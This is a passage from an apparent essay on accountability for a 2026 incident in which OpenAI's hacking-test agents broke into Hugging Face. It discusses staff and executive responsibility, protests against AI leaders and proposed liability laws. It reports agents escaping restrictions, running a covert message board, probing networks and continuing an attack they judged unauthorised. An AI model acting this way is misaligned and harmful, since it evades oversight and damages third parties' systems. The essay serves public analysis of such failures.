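| 5–7 July | Found that agents had taken control of an internal service, repaired it, and resumed testing | Incident responders; who approved the restart is unknown |
| 8–19 July | Did not notice that the agents were online again | Unknown |

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company improved that system after studying the attack, so the version it had in July might have done worse.

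By the time of the 27 June advice, the responders had already found that agents were using the internal service as a message board. Yet OpenAI says the leaders handling the next incident, eight days later, did not know the board existed. At least two groups inside the company had seen part of the danger, but neither group's knowledge reached the people who decided whether testing could resume.

METR's investigation cannot fill the gaps in the table. It gives the public an outside account of what the agents did, but its terms excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies, so the public has only OpenAI's account of what its employees did. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove any information that was not already public. METR took no payment, and it says OpenAI removed nothing important to its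 conclusions beyond what its report notes. It also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its wording.

### The problem of many hands, level by level

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about government officials. He argued that when many people have shaped a policy, each official should be judged individually, by asking what they contributed and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion. He thought an official could also be at fault for a defect in the organisation that he should have noticed and could have corrected. Thompson rejected putting all the blame on whoever is at the top, even for things that person could not have known or prevented, and he rejected blaming the organisation as a whole because that lets each member off too lightly.

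By that standard, the researchers who set up the tests are hard to blame for switching off the safeguards. A test of a restrained model would not have shown how dangerous the model could be, and the agents escaped through flaws nobody had known about. Leaving out the monitors is harder to defend, since watching an agent does not restrain it. It isn't known whether the researchers made that choice.

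If the team's leader knew in late May that agents were reaching the internet, that person had the standing to raise the alarm. OpenAI has not said whether the leader knew or whom the team told. The company now plans clearer rules about when staff must report such behaviour and to whom, which suggests that the old rules were unclear. Unclear rules would partly excuse a failure to report, but staff could still have asked whom to tell.

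The security staff made the clearest mistake when they advised against stopping the test on 27 June. In their defence, suspicious network activity is expected during a hacking test, and they may not have heard about the sightings in May. They also only gave advice, which somebody with more authority may have accepted.

Nothing published shows that Sam Altman knew of any of these warnings before the attack. He is accountable for how the company was organised, though he isn't to blame merely because he is chief executive. In its plan, OpenAI promises to clarify who can halt a test and who can approve its restart, which a company testing hundreds of hacking agents should have settled beforehand. Altman had been warning about superhuman machines since 2015, so he especially should have asked who could turn one off. The charge against him is negligence, which does not require that he knew of the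 particular danger.

The board's role is the least visible. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's directors oversees safety and security, and OpenAI says the investigation and its remedies went through its usual safety governance. The company has not said whether the directors asked about internal tests before July. They depended on what executives told them, as Helen Toner and her colleagues had in 2023, but after that experience the directors had less excuse if they did not ask.

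### Can a company be to blame?

Most people in this account can plead some ignorance, but between them, the company's staff had all the information it needed. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that in such cases the organisation itself can be responsible, as well as the people in it.

Their argument depends on showing that a group can hold a view its members do not. Suppose three managers must decide whether to run a risky test. They agree that they should run it only if the test area is secure, the agents will work separately, and the results will be useful.

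| | Secure? | Separate? | Useful? | Run the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Manager B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Manager C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

If the company votes on each question and follows the answers, it will run the test, even though all three managers think it shouldn't. Each can truthfully say he opposed it. List and Pettit conclude that a well-organised group can form judgements and act on them in its own right. Such a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice that matters morally, can understand its options and get evidence about them, and controls which one it takes.

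OpenAI meets these conditions. It had to choose whether to keep testing, its staff had seen the warning signs, and it could have stopped. It lacked a good way of bringing those warnings together, but a company is responsible for that in roughly the way a person is responsible for not reading their mail.

List and Pettit fear that without corporate responsibility, some serious harms would occur with no one answering for them. They cite the Herald of Free Enterprise, a British ferry that capsized in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the courts convicted no one.

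The obvious objection to blaming the company is that its officers will use it to escape blame themselves. A company cannot go to prison, and its shareholders pay its fines. When Citigroup settled with the SEC over its mortgage disclosures, the bank paid hundreds of times as much as the two executives who were charged. List and Pettit reply that even when a company is to blame, individuals remain responsible for carrying out its decisions and for designing the procedures that produced them. This is right in principle, and it applies to Altman, who has led OpenAI for most of its history. In practice, a settlement with the company often ends the matter, and the objection is a good one against prosecutors who stop there.

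### Blaming the machine

OpenAI quotes written reasoning from agents that noted the attack was probably unauthorised and carried on. A person who did the same could not credibly plead ignorance. Other agents refused to take part, and one that withdrew described the activity as "clearly unethical".

People disagree about whether a model that produces such sentences understands them in the way that blame requires. Punishing it would also be pointless unless it can suffer or learn from the punishment. OpenAI shut down the main model and locked away its files as a precaution rather than a punishment.

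The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which learn for themselves create a "responsibility gap", because their makers cannot predict what they will do and so cannot fairly be blamed for it. The gap is narrow in this case. Nobody could have predicted the exact route the agents took, but by 27 June people at OpenAI knew that the agents were communicating and probing the network, so OpenAI can't say that the break-in came as a surprise.

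Even if the agents deserve some blame, that does not reduce the blame deserved by the people who ran them. Someone who hires a known burglar to guard a shop is still at fault if the burglar robs it.

Mathias Biilmann, who runs the web company Netlify, thinks that descriptions of these incidents hide the humans involved. In *Natural pacing through human accountability*, Biilmann (2026) objects to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's account of the agents as a series of "secret AI civilizations". He points out that training and testing are expensive projects that large teams carry out on purpose, and that if Netlify's systems attacked a competitor, nobody would let him blame the servers. He would have preferred METR to title its investigation as one into OpenAI's cyberattack rather than into agents' behaviour.

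That title would suggest that OpenAI meant to attack, which nobody has shown. METR also had good reason to describe the agents' behaviour, since engineers need to understand it to prevent a repeat. But the limits OpenAI set on METR's work excluded the human decisions, so Biilmann's complaint is fairer as a criticism of OpenAI's terms than of METR's title.

Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, makes a similar charge using the writer Dan Davies's term "accountability sink", an arrangement that lets people pass on blame until it disappears. In her view, OpenAI presented a weapon it had made as a mysterious creature it had discovered. The charge is only partly fair. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, but in the same account it admitted that it had left out safeguards and been slow to act on warnings. It blamed its own procedures, though no particular person.

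Experiments give limited support to the worry that human-sounding descriptions shift blame. Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, published in *PLOS ONE*, reports three studies of how people assign blame when an AI system does something wrong. In the first, 180 people read stories based on real incidents, such as software that labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. They rated how much of a mind the AI seemed to have and divided 100 per cent of the responsibility among the AI, the programmer, the company and the government. Each extra point on the seven-point mind scale went with about 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and about 3 points less for the company.

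This was only a correlation, so the next study, with 163 people, described the AI to some readers as having a name, an age, hobbies and a dog. Those readers blamed the AI more than the others did, by about two thirds of a point on a seven-point scale, but they did not blame the company significantly less. In the last study, 101 people read about an AI that had shown violent videos to a child. Those who read that the AI was "a fun-loving guy" called Tony gave it a larger share of the blame and the company a smaller share.

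The company's share of the blame fell only in the two studies where participants had to divide a fixed total, so blaming one party more meant blaming another less. When participants could blame each party as much as they liked, the company was blamed no less. The last study's results are also only just significant, and only because Joo used a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect in one direction. The AI never received as much blame as the company. Calling the agents a civilisation may therefore lead people to blame the machine more without doing much to protect OpenAI, unless an inquiry or a newspaper treats blame as a fixed total to be divided.

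### Who has had to answer

Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Intent matters for any prosecution because the main American law against hacking punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. An employee who did not know what the agents were doing had no such intention.

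Politicians addressed their questions to Altman by name. On 9 September, Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, wrote to Altman that new evidence had led him to open an inquiry, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Hawley asked Altman 16 questions. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless". Recklessness normally means knowing about a risk and taking it anyway, and the published record does not support that charge against Altman himself. Senators of both parties sent the company questions. No findings from Hawley's inquiry are known.

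The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can compel answers. In October it confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). In subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, the agency asks for records of safety incidents, safeguards and marketing. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that, according to a source who spoke to Axios, the agency also planned to seek testimony from top executives. Their testimony could supply the names missing from the table of decisions.

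In September the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suggested a simpler approach. He said that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests should be liable for harm if the tests result in hacks, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Under such a rule a court could make the company pay without deciding which employee was at fault. That would avoid the problem of many hands, but the court would not find out who did what.

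By mid-November California had also sued OpenAI. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knowingly ran dangerous models in a flawed test area without enough supervision, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. He also accuses the company of misleading the public and breaking the state's unfair competition law. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents but had made only 27 public. If that is true, the case against the company's leaders becomes stronger, because someone who knew about the incidents decided which ones to disclose. No court has ruled on these allegations.

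By December 2026, no named person was publicly known to have been charged, fined or dismissed over the break-in. Investigators had hardly had time to reach that point, so penalties could still follow. But the inquiries were mostly aimed at the company, and Altman had so far only been asked questions.

### A leading company stops some work alone

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped some of its work without waiting for its rivals, which bears on the excuse of competitive pressure. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the model mainly responsible and of models derived from it. In August it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves through trial and reward, for models it intended to release. That pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

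OpenAI paused again after an agent in training got round its internet restrictions on 20 September. Press Trust of India reported that this pause covered other training, testing and use of its most capable models where they could operate software tools. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted limits in internal tests.

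OpenAI says the August measures came at "significant cost and delays" to its research but gives no figure. Nobody has shown that its rivals gained from any of the pauses. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, but it must have begun work on that model long before. A few weeks' delay may be too short to have a noticeable effect on the race.

These events weaken the claim that a leader who holds back will be overtaken or removed, but they don't refute it. OpenAI stopped for weeks, and the people who want a slowdown are asking for months or years. It also stopped after a public disaster, when it might have lost customers and staff by carrying on. Houser suspects that a slowdown could suit a company that wants more time to raise its revenue before selling shares to the public. If she is right, the pauses were a smaller sacrifice than they appear.

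Official pressure cannot fully explain them either. The July and August measures came before Hawley's letter and the FTC's subpoenas, so OpenAI's leaders were already willing to stop some work.

The excuse of competition is weakest for the decisions that led to the break-in. Stopping ExploitGym on 27 June would have delayed one internal test while OpenAI's staff found out what the agents were doing. No customer was waiting for the results, and no rival would have learned of the delay. OpenAI has not claimed that competition forced it to continue, and since it could pause training for two weeks in August, it could have paused the test for a few days in June.

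## Campaigns against named AI leaders, and whether they distract from reform

Protesters had been confronting AI companies for months before the break-in at Hugging Face, and by the summer of 2026 they were denouncing chief executives by name. Critics of these campaigns say that anger at a few famous people takes attention that should go to new rules.

### From hunger strikes to marches

On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. He took electrolytes and vitamins but no calories, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025). Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* reports that he fasted for 30 days but did not get Anthropic to pause. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London the same September.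 His statement, *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, called on the company's management, directors and employees to do everything in their power to stop the race.

Trazzi then organised marches called Stop the AI Race, which focused on the people in charge. In March 2026, nearly 200 people walked from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI to demand that Dario Amodei publicly commit to a pause. A second march, on 11 July, drew about 400 people according to Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026), or just over 200 according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. Trazzi led the crowd in chanting expletives against Amodei and Sam Altman.

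The demand behind the chants was much milder. Stop the AI Race asks the head of every major laboratory to promise to pause if all the others credibly do the same. Trazzi told the marchers that the leaders "can't stop the race, unless other people stop". He therefore accepts competitive pressure as a reason for racing, but not for refusing to make the promise. The distinction is sensible, though a single refusal would cancel the promise, as with Anthropic's pledge of June 2026. Trazzi's group also wants an international agreement, including China, that would let companies keep using their present models but not train more capable ones.

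The protests continued on 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, when AI researchers and local people demonstrated at its headquarters (Katsuyama, 2026, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*). Four days later Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike there, and he was on his tenth day when Pho (2026) wrote about him in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that Callender wants Anthropic to stop using AI to improve AI and to put at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty. He has also asked Californians to ring their governor and request a legislative session on the subject, according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*. No company could spend 80 per cent of its revenue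 on lobbying and stay in business, but Callender's requests for a treaty and a legislative session show that he is still seeking reform.

### An attack on Altman's home

Before dawn on 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the gate of Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man. Two days later, someone fired a shot from a car near the house. Police booked two people for negligently firing a gun, so the shooting may have been unrelated to AI. Nobody was hurt in either incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Opposition Toward OpenAI Brings Two Violent Attacks on CEO's Home* (2026). The man accused of throwing the petrol bomb was still awaiting a preliminary hearing in July, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

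The suspect in the firebombing of Sam Altman's home had written online that humanity was heading for extinction because "a few insecure men at the top" had decided so, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, condemned the attack and said the suspect had posted 34 messages on its public chat server but had no other involvement with the group. Stop AI, another campaign group, also condemned the violence, according to The Zambian Observer's *A flaming Molotov cocktail hits OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*.

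In a blog post quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses Molotov cocktail attack on his home* (2026), Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". He also called the fear of AI justified and said he welcomed criticism in good faith. One man's alleged attack on Altman's home does not make it wrong to criticise Altman, but it gives campaigners a reason to be careful about how they do it. PauseAI also argues that frightened people with no peaceful outlet are more likely to act alone.

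### A plea for stigma, and the replies

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, makes the most forceful case for condemning people in the AI industry. In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), he argued for a non-violent movement against AI, saying that violence for a social cause almost always backfires because activists lose their moral advantage. He went further on LessWrong in 2025, after Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute urged people to show more courage in speaking about the danger. Miller replied that they also needed the courage to call those who lead, fund, staff and defend the industry evil, and to ostracise them.

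He gave two main reasons. The first was that people judge other people, not abstract forces such as competition. If campaigners say that a company is gambling with every child's life but stay friendly with the people who run it, the public will conclude that the campaigners don't mean it. The second was that laws work badly without stigma, because police and officials enforce a rule firmly only when they believe in it. He cited slavery, landmines and chemical weapons as things that people came to see as shameful as well as illegal. He thinks those who leave the industry and tell the public what they saw should be able to redeem themselves.

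Many readers of LessWrong share his fears about AI, but a good number disagreed with him. Some were willing to call the work an atrocity but objected that doing something terrible does not make someone a terrible person. They thought most of those doing it were ordinary people who told themselves a comforting story. One remarked that the world would be much safer if only evil people could end it. A person who worked on alignment at OpenAI said that this kind of talk, and another reader's comparison with Adolf Eichmann, made him not want to engage with the people using it.

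Another reader compared Miller's plan with militant veganism. When almost everyone eats meat and a campaigner calls meat-eaters murderers, onlookers have to decide which of the two is the villain, and they usually pick the campaigner. The reader argued that stigma works once most people agree, so a small movement should use its credibility to win them over. Campaigners who insist on condemning someone, the reader suggested, should stick to chief executives. A third person rejected the comparison because most people eat meat but hardly anyone builds AI, so condemning AI developers does not accuse the public.

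Miller later took his argument to a conservative audience. A LessWrong user replying to *We need to morally stigmatize anyone associated with building AGI/ASI* thought the strategy might be sensible but warned that Miller's description of AI as a left-wing project might lead people on the left to support it.

Miller is right that a moral charge needs someone to answer it. But calling someone evil judges their whole character, and nothing in the record of Altman's or Amodei's decisions requires that judgement. A narrower charge is also harder to dismiss. Altman can reject being called evil as mere abuse, but if he is told that he should have settled who could halt the hacking tests at OpenAI, he has to explain why he didn't.

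### How blame could get in the way of reform

Someone could think that Altman and Amodei deserve all of the marchers' criticism and still oppose these campaigns because the marchers should focus on something else.

Public attention is limited, and a quarrel about a famous man is much easier to follow than a bill on safety testing. Journalists report the quarrel, and legislators summon him to a hearing when they could be drafting a rule. If he apologises or resigns, many people assume that the problem has gone away, but his successor faces the same rivals and investors, and there is still no law. A company might prefer this outcome, since replacing its chief executive is less of a burden than being regulated. Blame may also make AI leaders less willing to cooperate on a slowdown. Amodei and Altman would have to agree to any common limit on speed, and each may be less willing to admit a danger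 if his critics will treat the admission as proof of guilt.

All of this is plausible, but it is evidence of harm only if the attention given to blame would otherwise have gone to reform. Suppose a sober campaign for a testing law reaches 100,000 people and 5 per cent of them write to a legislator, producing 5,000 letters. A campaign that attacks a chief executive by name might reach 300,000, of whom only 2 per cent write because the quarrel distracts the rest. The law still gets 6,000 letters. If the attack had only doubled the audience, the law would have got 4,000 letters and the campaign would have hurt it. A critic therefore has to show both that blame distracts the people who hear it and that this loss outweighs any growth in the audience.

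### Young and Nussbaum on shared responsibility

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young gave the systemic view its best-known philosophical defence in *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011 after her death. She describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat because a developer is converting the building. Sandy needs an affordable home within reach of her job, and spends her savings on a car so she can live further out. She then finds a flat, but cannot pay the three months' rent the landlord wants in advance. Everyone she deals with behaves lawfully and most are kind, but she and her children still face homelessness.

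Young calls this structural injustice, in which many people, each following accepted rules for their own ends, together leave others vulnerable. Blame suits a wrong with an identifiable culprit, such as an arsonist who burns down Sandy's building, but not the housing market, where blaming a few people implicitly clears everyone else and the accused defend themselves and point to others. Young wanted participants in such a system to accept a forward-looking, political responsibility to join with others in changing it. How much each person should do depends on their power, how far they benefit, their interest in change and their ability to act with others.

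Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, admired it but thought that this part excused people too easily. If Young says that I have a duty to help change an unjust system, and I do nothing for a year, I have failed in that duty. It is strange to say that I deserve no blame for that year and simply have the same duty for the next. I could then put it off for ever and never be at fault. Young did allow criticism of people who fail to act, but she distinguished this from blame, and it is hard to see much difference when the person had great power and no good reason for doing nothing.

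Young's theory also gives the heads of AI companies only a limited defense. She still blamed people who do identifiable wrong within an unjust system, such as a factory owner who breaks safety laws. Under her theory, responsibility is also greatest for those with the most power and the most to gain, so a chief executive has a far heavier duty than someone who uses a chatbot.

We can use Nussbaum's reply to decide what to examine in a leader's record. Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 for an agency to license the most powerful AI systems. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the California safety bill, arguing that such rules should be federal. That is a respectable reason if the company was then working hard for a federal law. Otherwise, Altman is to blame for the delay in regulation, even if he did nothing wrong by starting the company.

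### What experiments on nudges found

The best evidence that attention to individuals can weaken reform comes from research on consumers, which the behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein reviewed in *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022). An i-frame policy tries to change what individuals do within the existing rules, for example by reminding them to save for retirement. An s-frame policy changes the rules, for example by making employers pay into a pension. Chater and Loewenstein had both worked on i-frame policies and concluded that they had helped to misdirect policy. The gains were usually small. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos found that nudges in 126 trials by two large American "nudge units", covering 23 million people, raised the share who did as intended by an average of 1.4 percentage points.

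Chater and Loewenstein also argue that companies promote individual solutions to avoid regulation. The oil company BP, for instance, popularised the idea of a personal carbon footprint, which draws drivers' attention to their own emissions instead of BP's.

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein tested whether offering a small measure can reduce support for a large one in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax* (2019). They asked some participants about a carbon tax alone. Others could also support a nudge that would sign households up for green electricity unless they opted out. In six experiments, including one with people involved in making policy, support for the tax was lower when the nudge was on offer. Hagmann and his colleagues think the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply. The effect disappeared when they played down the cost of the tax and told participants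 how little the nudge would achieve.

*Costly Distractions* (2023), a later paper by Hagmann, Loewenstein, Chater and Liao, is closer to the question of blame. It reports two preregistered experiments with 1,800 people, on climate change, retirement saving and public health. Participants who read about policies aimed at individual behaviour were more likely to hold individuals responsible for solving the problem and less likely to hold organisations responsible. They were also more inclined to donate to a group that educates individuals than to one that seeks systemic reform.

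Other results are less discouraging. Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber reported in 2021 that getting people to think about their own sustainable behaviour rarely reduced their support for climate policy and sometimes increased it. People seem more likely to stop at a small step if they think it solves the problem, and more likely to go on to a larger one if they see the first as a sign of what they care about.

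### Why consumers are a poor guide to chief executives

The individuals in this research are shoppers, savers and householders, who have almost no power over the system. When BP tells drivers to watch their carbon footprint, it shifts responsibility away from the people who run an oil company, whereas a march against Altman places responsibility on the person who runs an AI company. Chater and Loewenstein complain largely that powerful organisations escape attention, so using this research to condemn such a march would be odd.

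The carbon tax experiments also offered participants a painless alternative to the tax, whereas condemning a chief executive is not usually a policy alternative to a testing law. In *Stop Blaming AI*, the left-wing commentator Egberto Willies (2026) blames executives for AI risk and also calls for independent testing, public enforcement and meaningful liability. Willies adds that investors reward the executives' decisions and politicians allow them.

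The research does apply to demands for a leader's dismissal. Like the green electricity nudge, a resignation can look like an easy solution. If marchers had called only for Altman to go, and he had gone, some of their supporters would probably have lost interest. Hagmann's result suggests that campaigners could counter this by saying openly how little a change of leader would do by itself. Helen Toner does something like this when she defends her vote to dismiss Altman.

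### When naming culprits helped to win rules

Scandals with recognisable villains have sometimes led legislatures to pass stalled bills. After Enron collapsed, the US House of Representatives passed a fairly weak bill on company accounts in April 2002, while a stricter one moved slowly through the Senate. On 25 June the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had hidden billions of dollars of costs. The Senate passed the stricter bill by 97 votes to 0 three weeks later, and President Bush signed the final law, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, before the end of July. Anger at executives did not distract from reform that summer, but it might have led only to hearings if the bill had not already been written.

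The history of tobacco is more mixed. In April 1994 the heads of seven American tobacco companies told a congressional committee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Television showed the scene repeatedly, and it became a symbol of the industry's dishonesty. In 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and accepted limits on advertising. But Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration power over cigarettes until 2009, so if shaming the executives helped, it worked slowly.

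There is better evidence that attacking the tobacco industry changed behaviour. From 2000 a national campaign called "truth" told American teenagers how tobacco companies had deceived them, and in one advertisement young people piled body bags outside a company's headquarters. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues (2005) found that smoking among students fell from 25.3 to 18.0 per cent between 1999 and 2002, and attributed about 22 per cent of the fall to the campaign. They did not measure support for laws.

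In *Banklash* (2024), Pepper Culpepper, Jae-Hee Jung and Taeku Lee found that people who read news stories about bank scandals became more favourable to financial regulation. This counts against the idea that stories of wrongdoing leave the public satisfied with blaming a few culprits. However, the stories were about banks, so the result doesn't show how people respond to stories that concentrate on one banker.

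Fossil-fuel campaigns offer another comparison. In 2012 the climate campaigner Bill McKibben called the industry public enemy number one and urged universities and pension funds to sell their shares in it. Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman, who analysed about 42,000 news articles from 2011 to 2015, concluded that his campaign helped bring once marginal ideas, such as a carbon tax, into the main debate. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect, in which a movement's radical wing changes how people see its moderates, for better or worse.

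Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) ran two experiments with 2,772 people, about animal rights and climate change, and found that participants supported a moderate group more when they had also read about a radical one. Radical tactics produced this result, but radical aims did not. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group. But Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff (2020) found that extreme protests lowered support for the movement that carried them out.

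These studies suggest that protests like Trazzi's could help more moderate campaigners if the public can tell the two groups apart. The 1,300 AI company employees who asked governments to prepare for a slowdown seem cautious compared with people who chant insults outside their offices. The benefit would disappear if the public came to see everyone who worries about AI as an extremist, and violence makes that more likely. Nobody has tested the matter directly by showing some people an attack on a named AI executive and others an account of the race, then measuring their support for the same law.

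### What the public thinks

Most large surveys have asked Americans how much they trust AI companies and whether they want rules, not whom they blame. In a Pew Research Center report published in April 2025, 59 per cent of respondents had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Distrust of the companies therefore doesn't seem to come with much confidence in the government's ability to restrain them.

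Even so, when Gallup surveyed Americans in spring 2025, 80 per cent preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if that means developing AI more slowly, and 9 per cent preferred developing it as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer rules. A campaign against Altman or Amodei therefore does not have to persuade most people that AI needs regulating, but it may still help by making the subject matter more to them. Aleesa Carbo, a student and AI researcher who joined the July march, told the San Francisco Chronicle that protests alone may not be enough but can get people to contact their representatives.

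Neither survey shows whether the public blames chief executives more than competition or weak government. A poll on that question should let people rate the blame of executives, companies and legislators separately, instead of making them divide a fixed total, as two of Joo's experiments did.

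## Laws that would make executives personally liable

In autumn 2026, politicians from both American parties proposed to punish AI companies for the damage their systems do, and some wanted to send executives to prison. None of the proposals had become law by early December. Six technology leaders promised internal controls and audits in an accord they signed with President Trump in September, but the accord is voluntary, as Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes. Senator Richard Blumenthal called it unenforceable because companies could stop being "morally bound", according to Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026).

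### Who could be punished

After the break-in at Hugging Face, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. In September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had called for criminal penalties for AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence and imprison people who defy the ban. The economist Dean Baker argues in *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences* (2026) that prosecutors can already use state law. Giorgos Tsetis, a co-founder of a hair-growth supplement company and investor in Anthropic and xAI, called for personal penalties in the Fortune article *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (2026).

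| Proposal | Whom it would punish | State of mind required | What would clear the accused | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Developers and operators of AI agents | Developers: knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack. Operators: knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused damage | For developers, reasonable safeguards | Not passed |
| Florida plan | Companies | Not announced in September | Not announced in September | Legislature next meets in March |
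| Sanders–Casar bill | People and companies | An attempt to break or evade the bans | No defence in the sponsors' summary | Not passed |
| Baker | Companies and executives | Criminal negligence | Adequate safeguards | Relies on existing law |
| Tsetis | Executives | Knew of serious risks, or hid or ignored warnings | An honest failure | An argument, not a bill |

Murphy said his bill would make the heads of big AI companies "develop responsibly or face prison time", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. But MeriTalk's summary mentions no special rule for chief executives. Under ordinary criminal law, prosecutors would have to show that a particular executive took part in the offence or helped others commit it. OpenAI could hardly have denied knowing that its agents might hack, since it was testing how well they did so. A trial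 would probably be about whether its safeguards were reasonable and who decided not to use better ones.

Existing law might cover some of this. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) points to the federal hacking law's clause on recklessly causing damage, which might apply to a company that disables safeguards and leaves a network connection open. But even this clause requires intentional access, which would be hard to prove against OpenAI's staff.

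Uthmeier's plan covers companies with "practical control" over a chatbot's design, training, deployment or safety settings, according to CBS News' *Florida AG proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. If the chatbot aided a crime, the company could face heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-ordered monitor or suspension of its business in Florida. Fox 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* noted that he had not explained how prosecutors would decide whether a chatbot had taken part in a crime. Aiding a crime normally means helping on purpose, and there is no established way to prove a chatbot's purpose in court.

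Uthmeier admitted that you "can't lock up a company behind bars" and said his office was looking into what executives knew, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026). He has already filed a civil suit against both OpenAI and Altman personally, accusing them of marketing ChatGPT as safe while ignoring internal warnings. Infobae's *Florida impulsa sanciones penales contra empresas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) dates the suit to 1 June. The law firm Dickinson Wright, in *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), expects other states to draft their own versions.

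Baker compares Altman to a drunk driver, who goes to jail because he knowingly makes an accident much more likely. Baker sets extinction aside and imagines smaller disasters, such as an AI system that hacks a city's traffic controls or falsifies the results of a drug trial. He would rather rely on state prosecutors than on a new federal regulator, because he distrusts the officials who would run it. But drunk driving is a crime even when nobody gets hurt, because legislators have set a limit on blood alcohol and the police can test for it. AI developers have no such limit, so prosecutors who rely on criminal negligence must usually wait until someone is harmed, then persuade a jury that the defendant was extremely careless. Baker's analogy is therefore a better argument for new safety rules than for relying on existing law.

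Tsetis wants consequences only for leaders who release a system knowing that it poses serious risks, who ignore or underfund their safety teams, or who hide problems from regulators and the public. He says that being liable for products his customers swallowed made him look for problems early. Liability gives executives a reason to do this only if the law considers what they should have known as well as what they knew. If only actual knowledge counts, an executive is safer when his staff tell him nothing, and Charles Prince could say he had not known about Citigroup's mortgage holdings.

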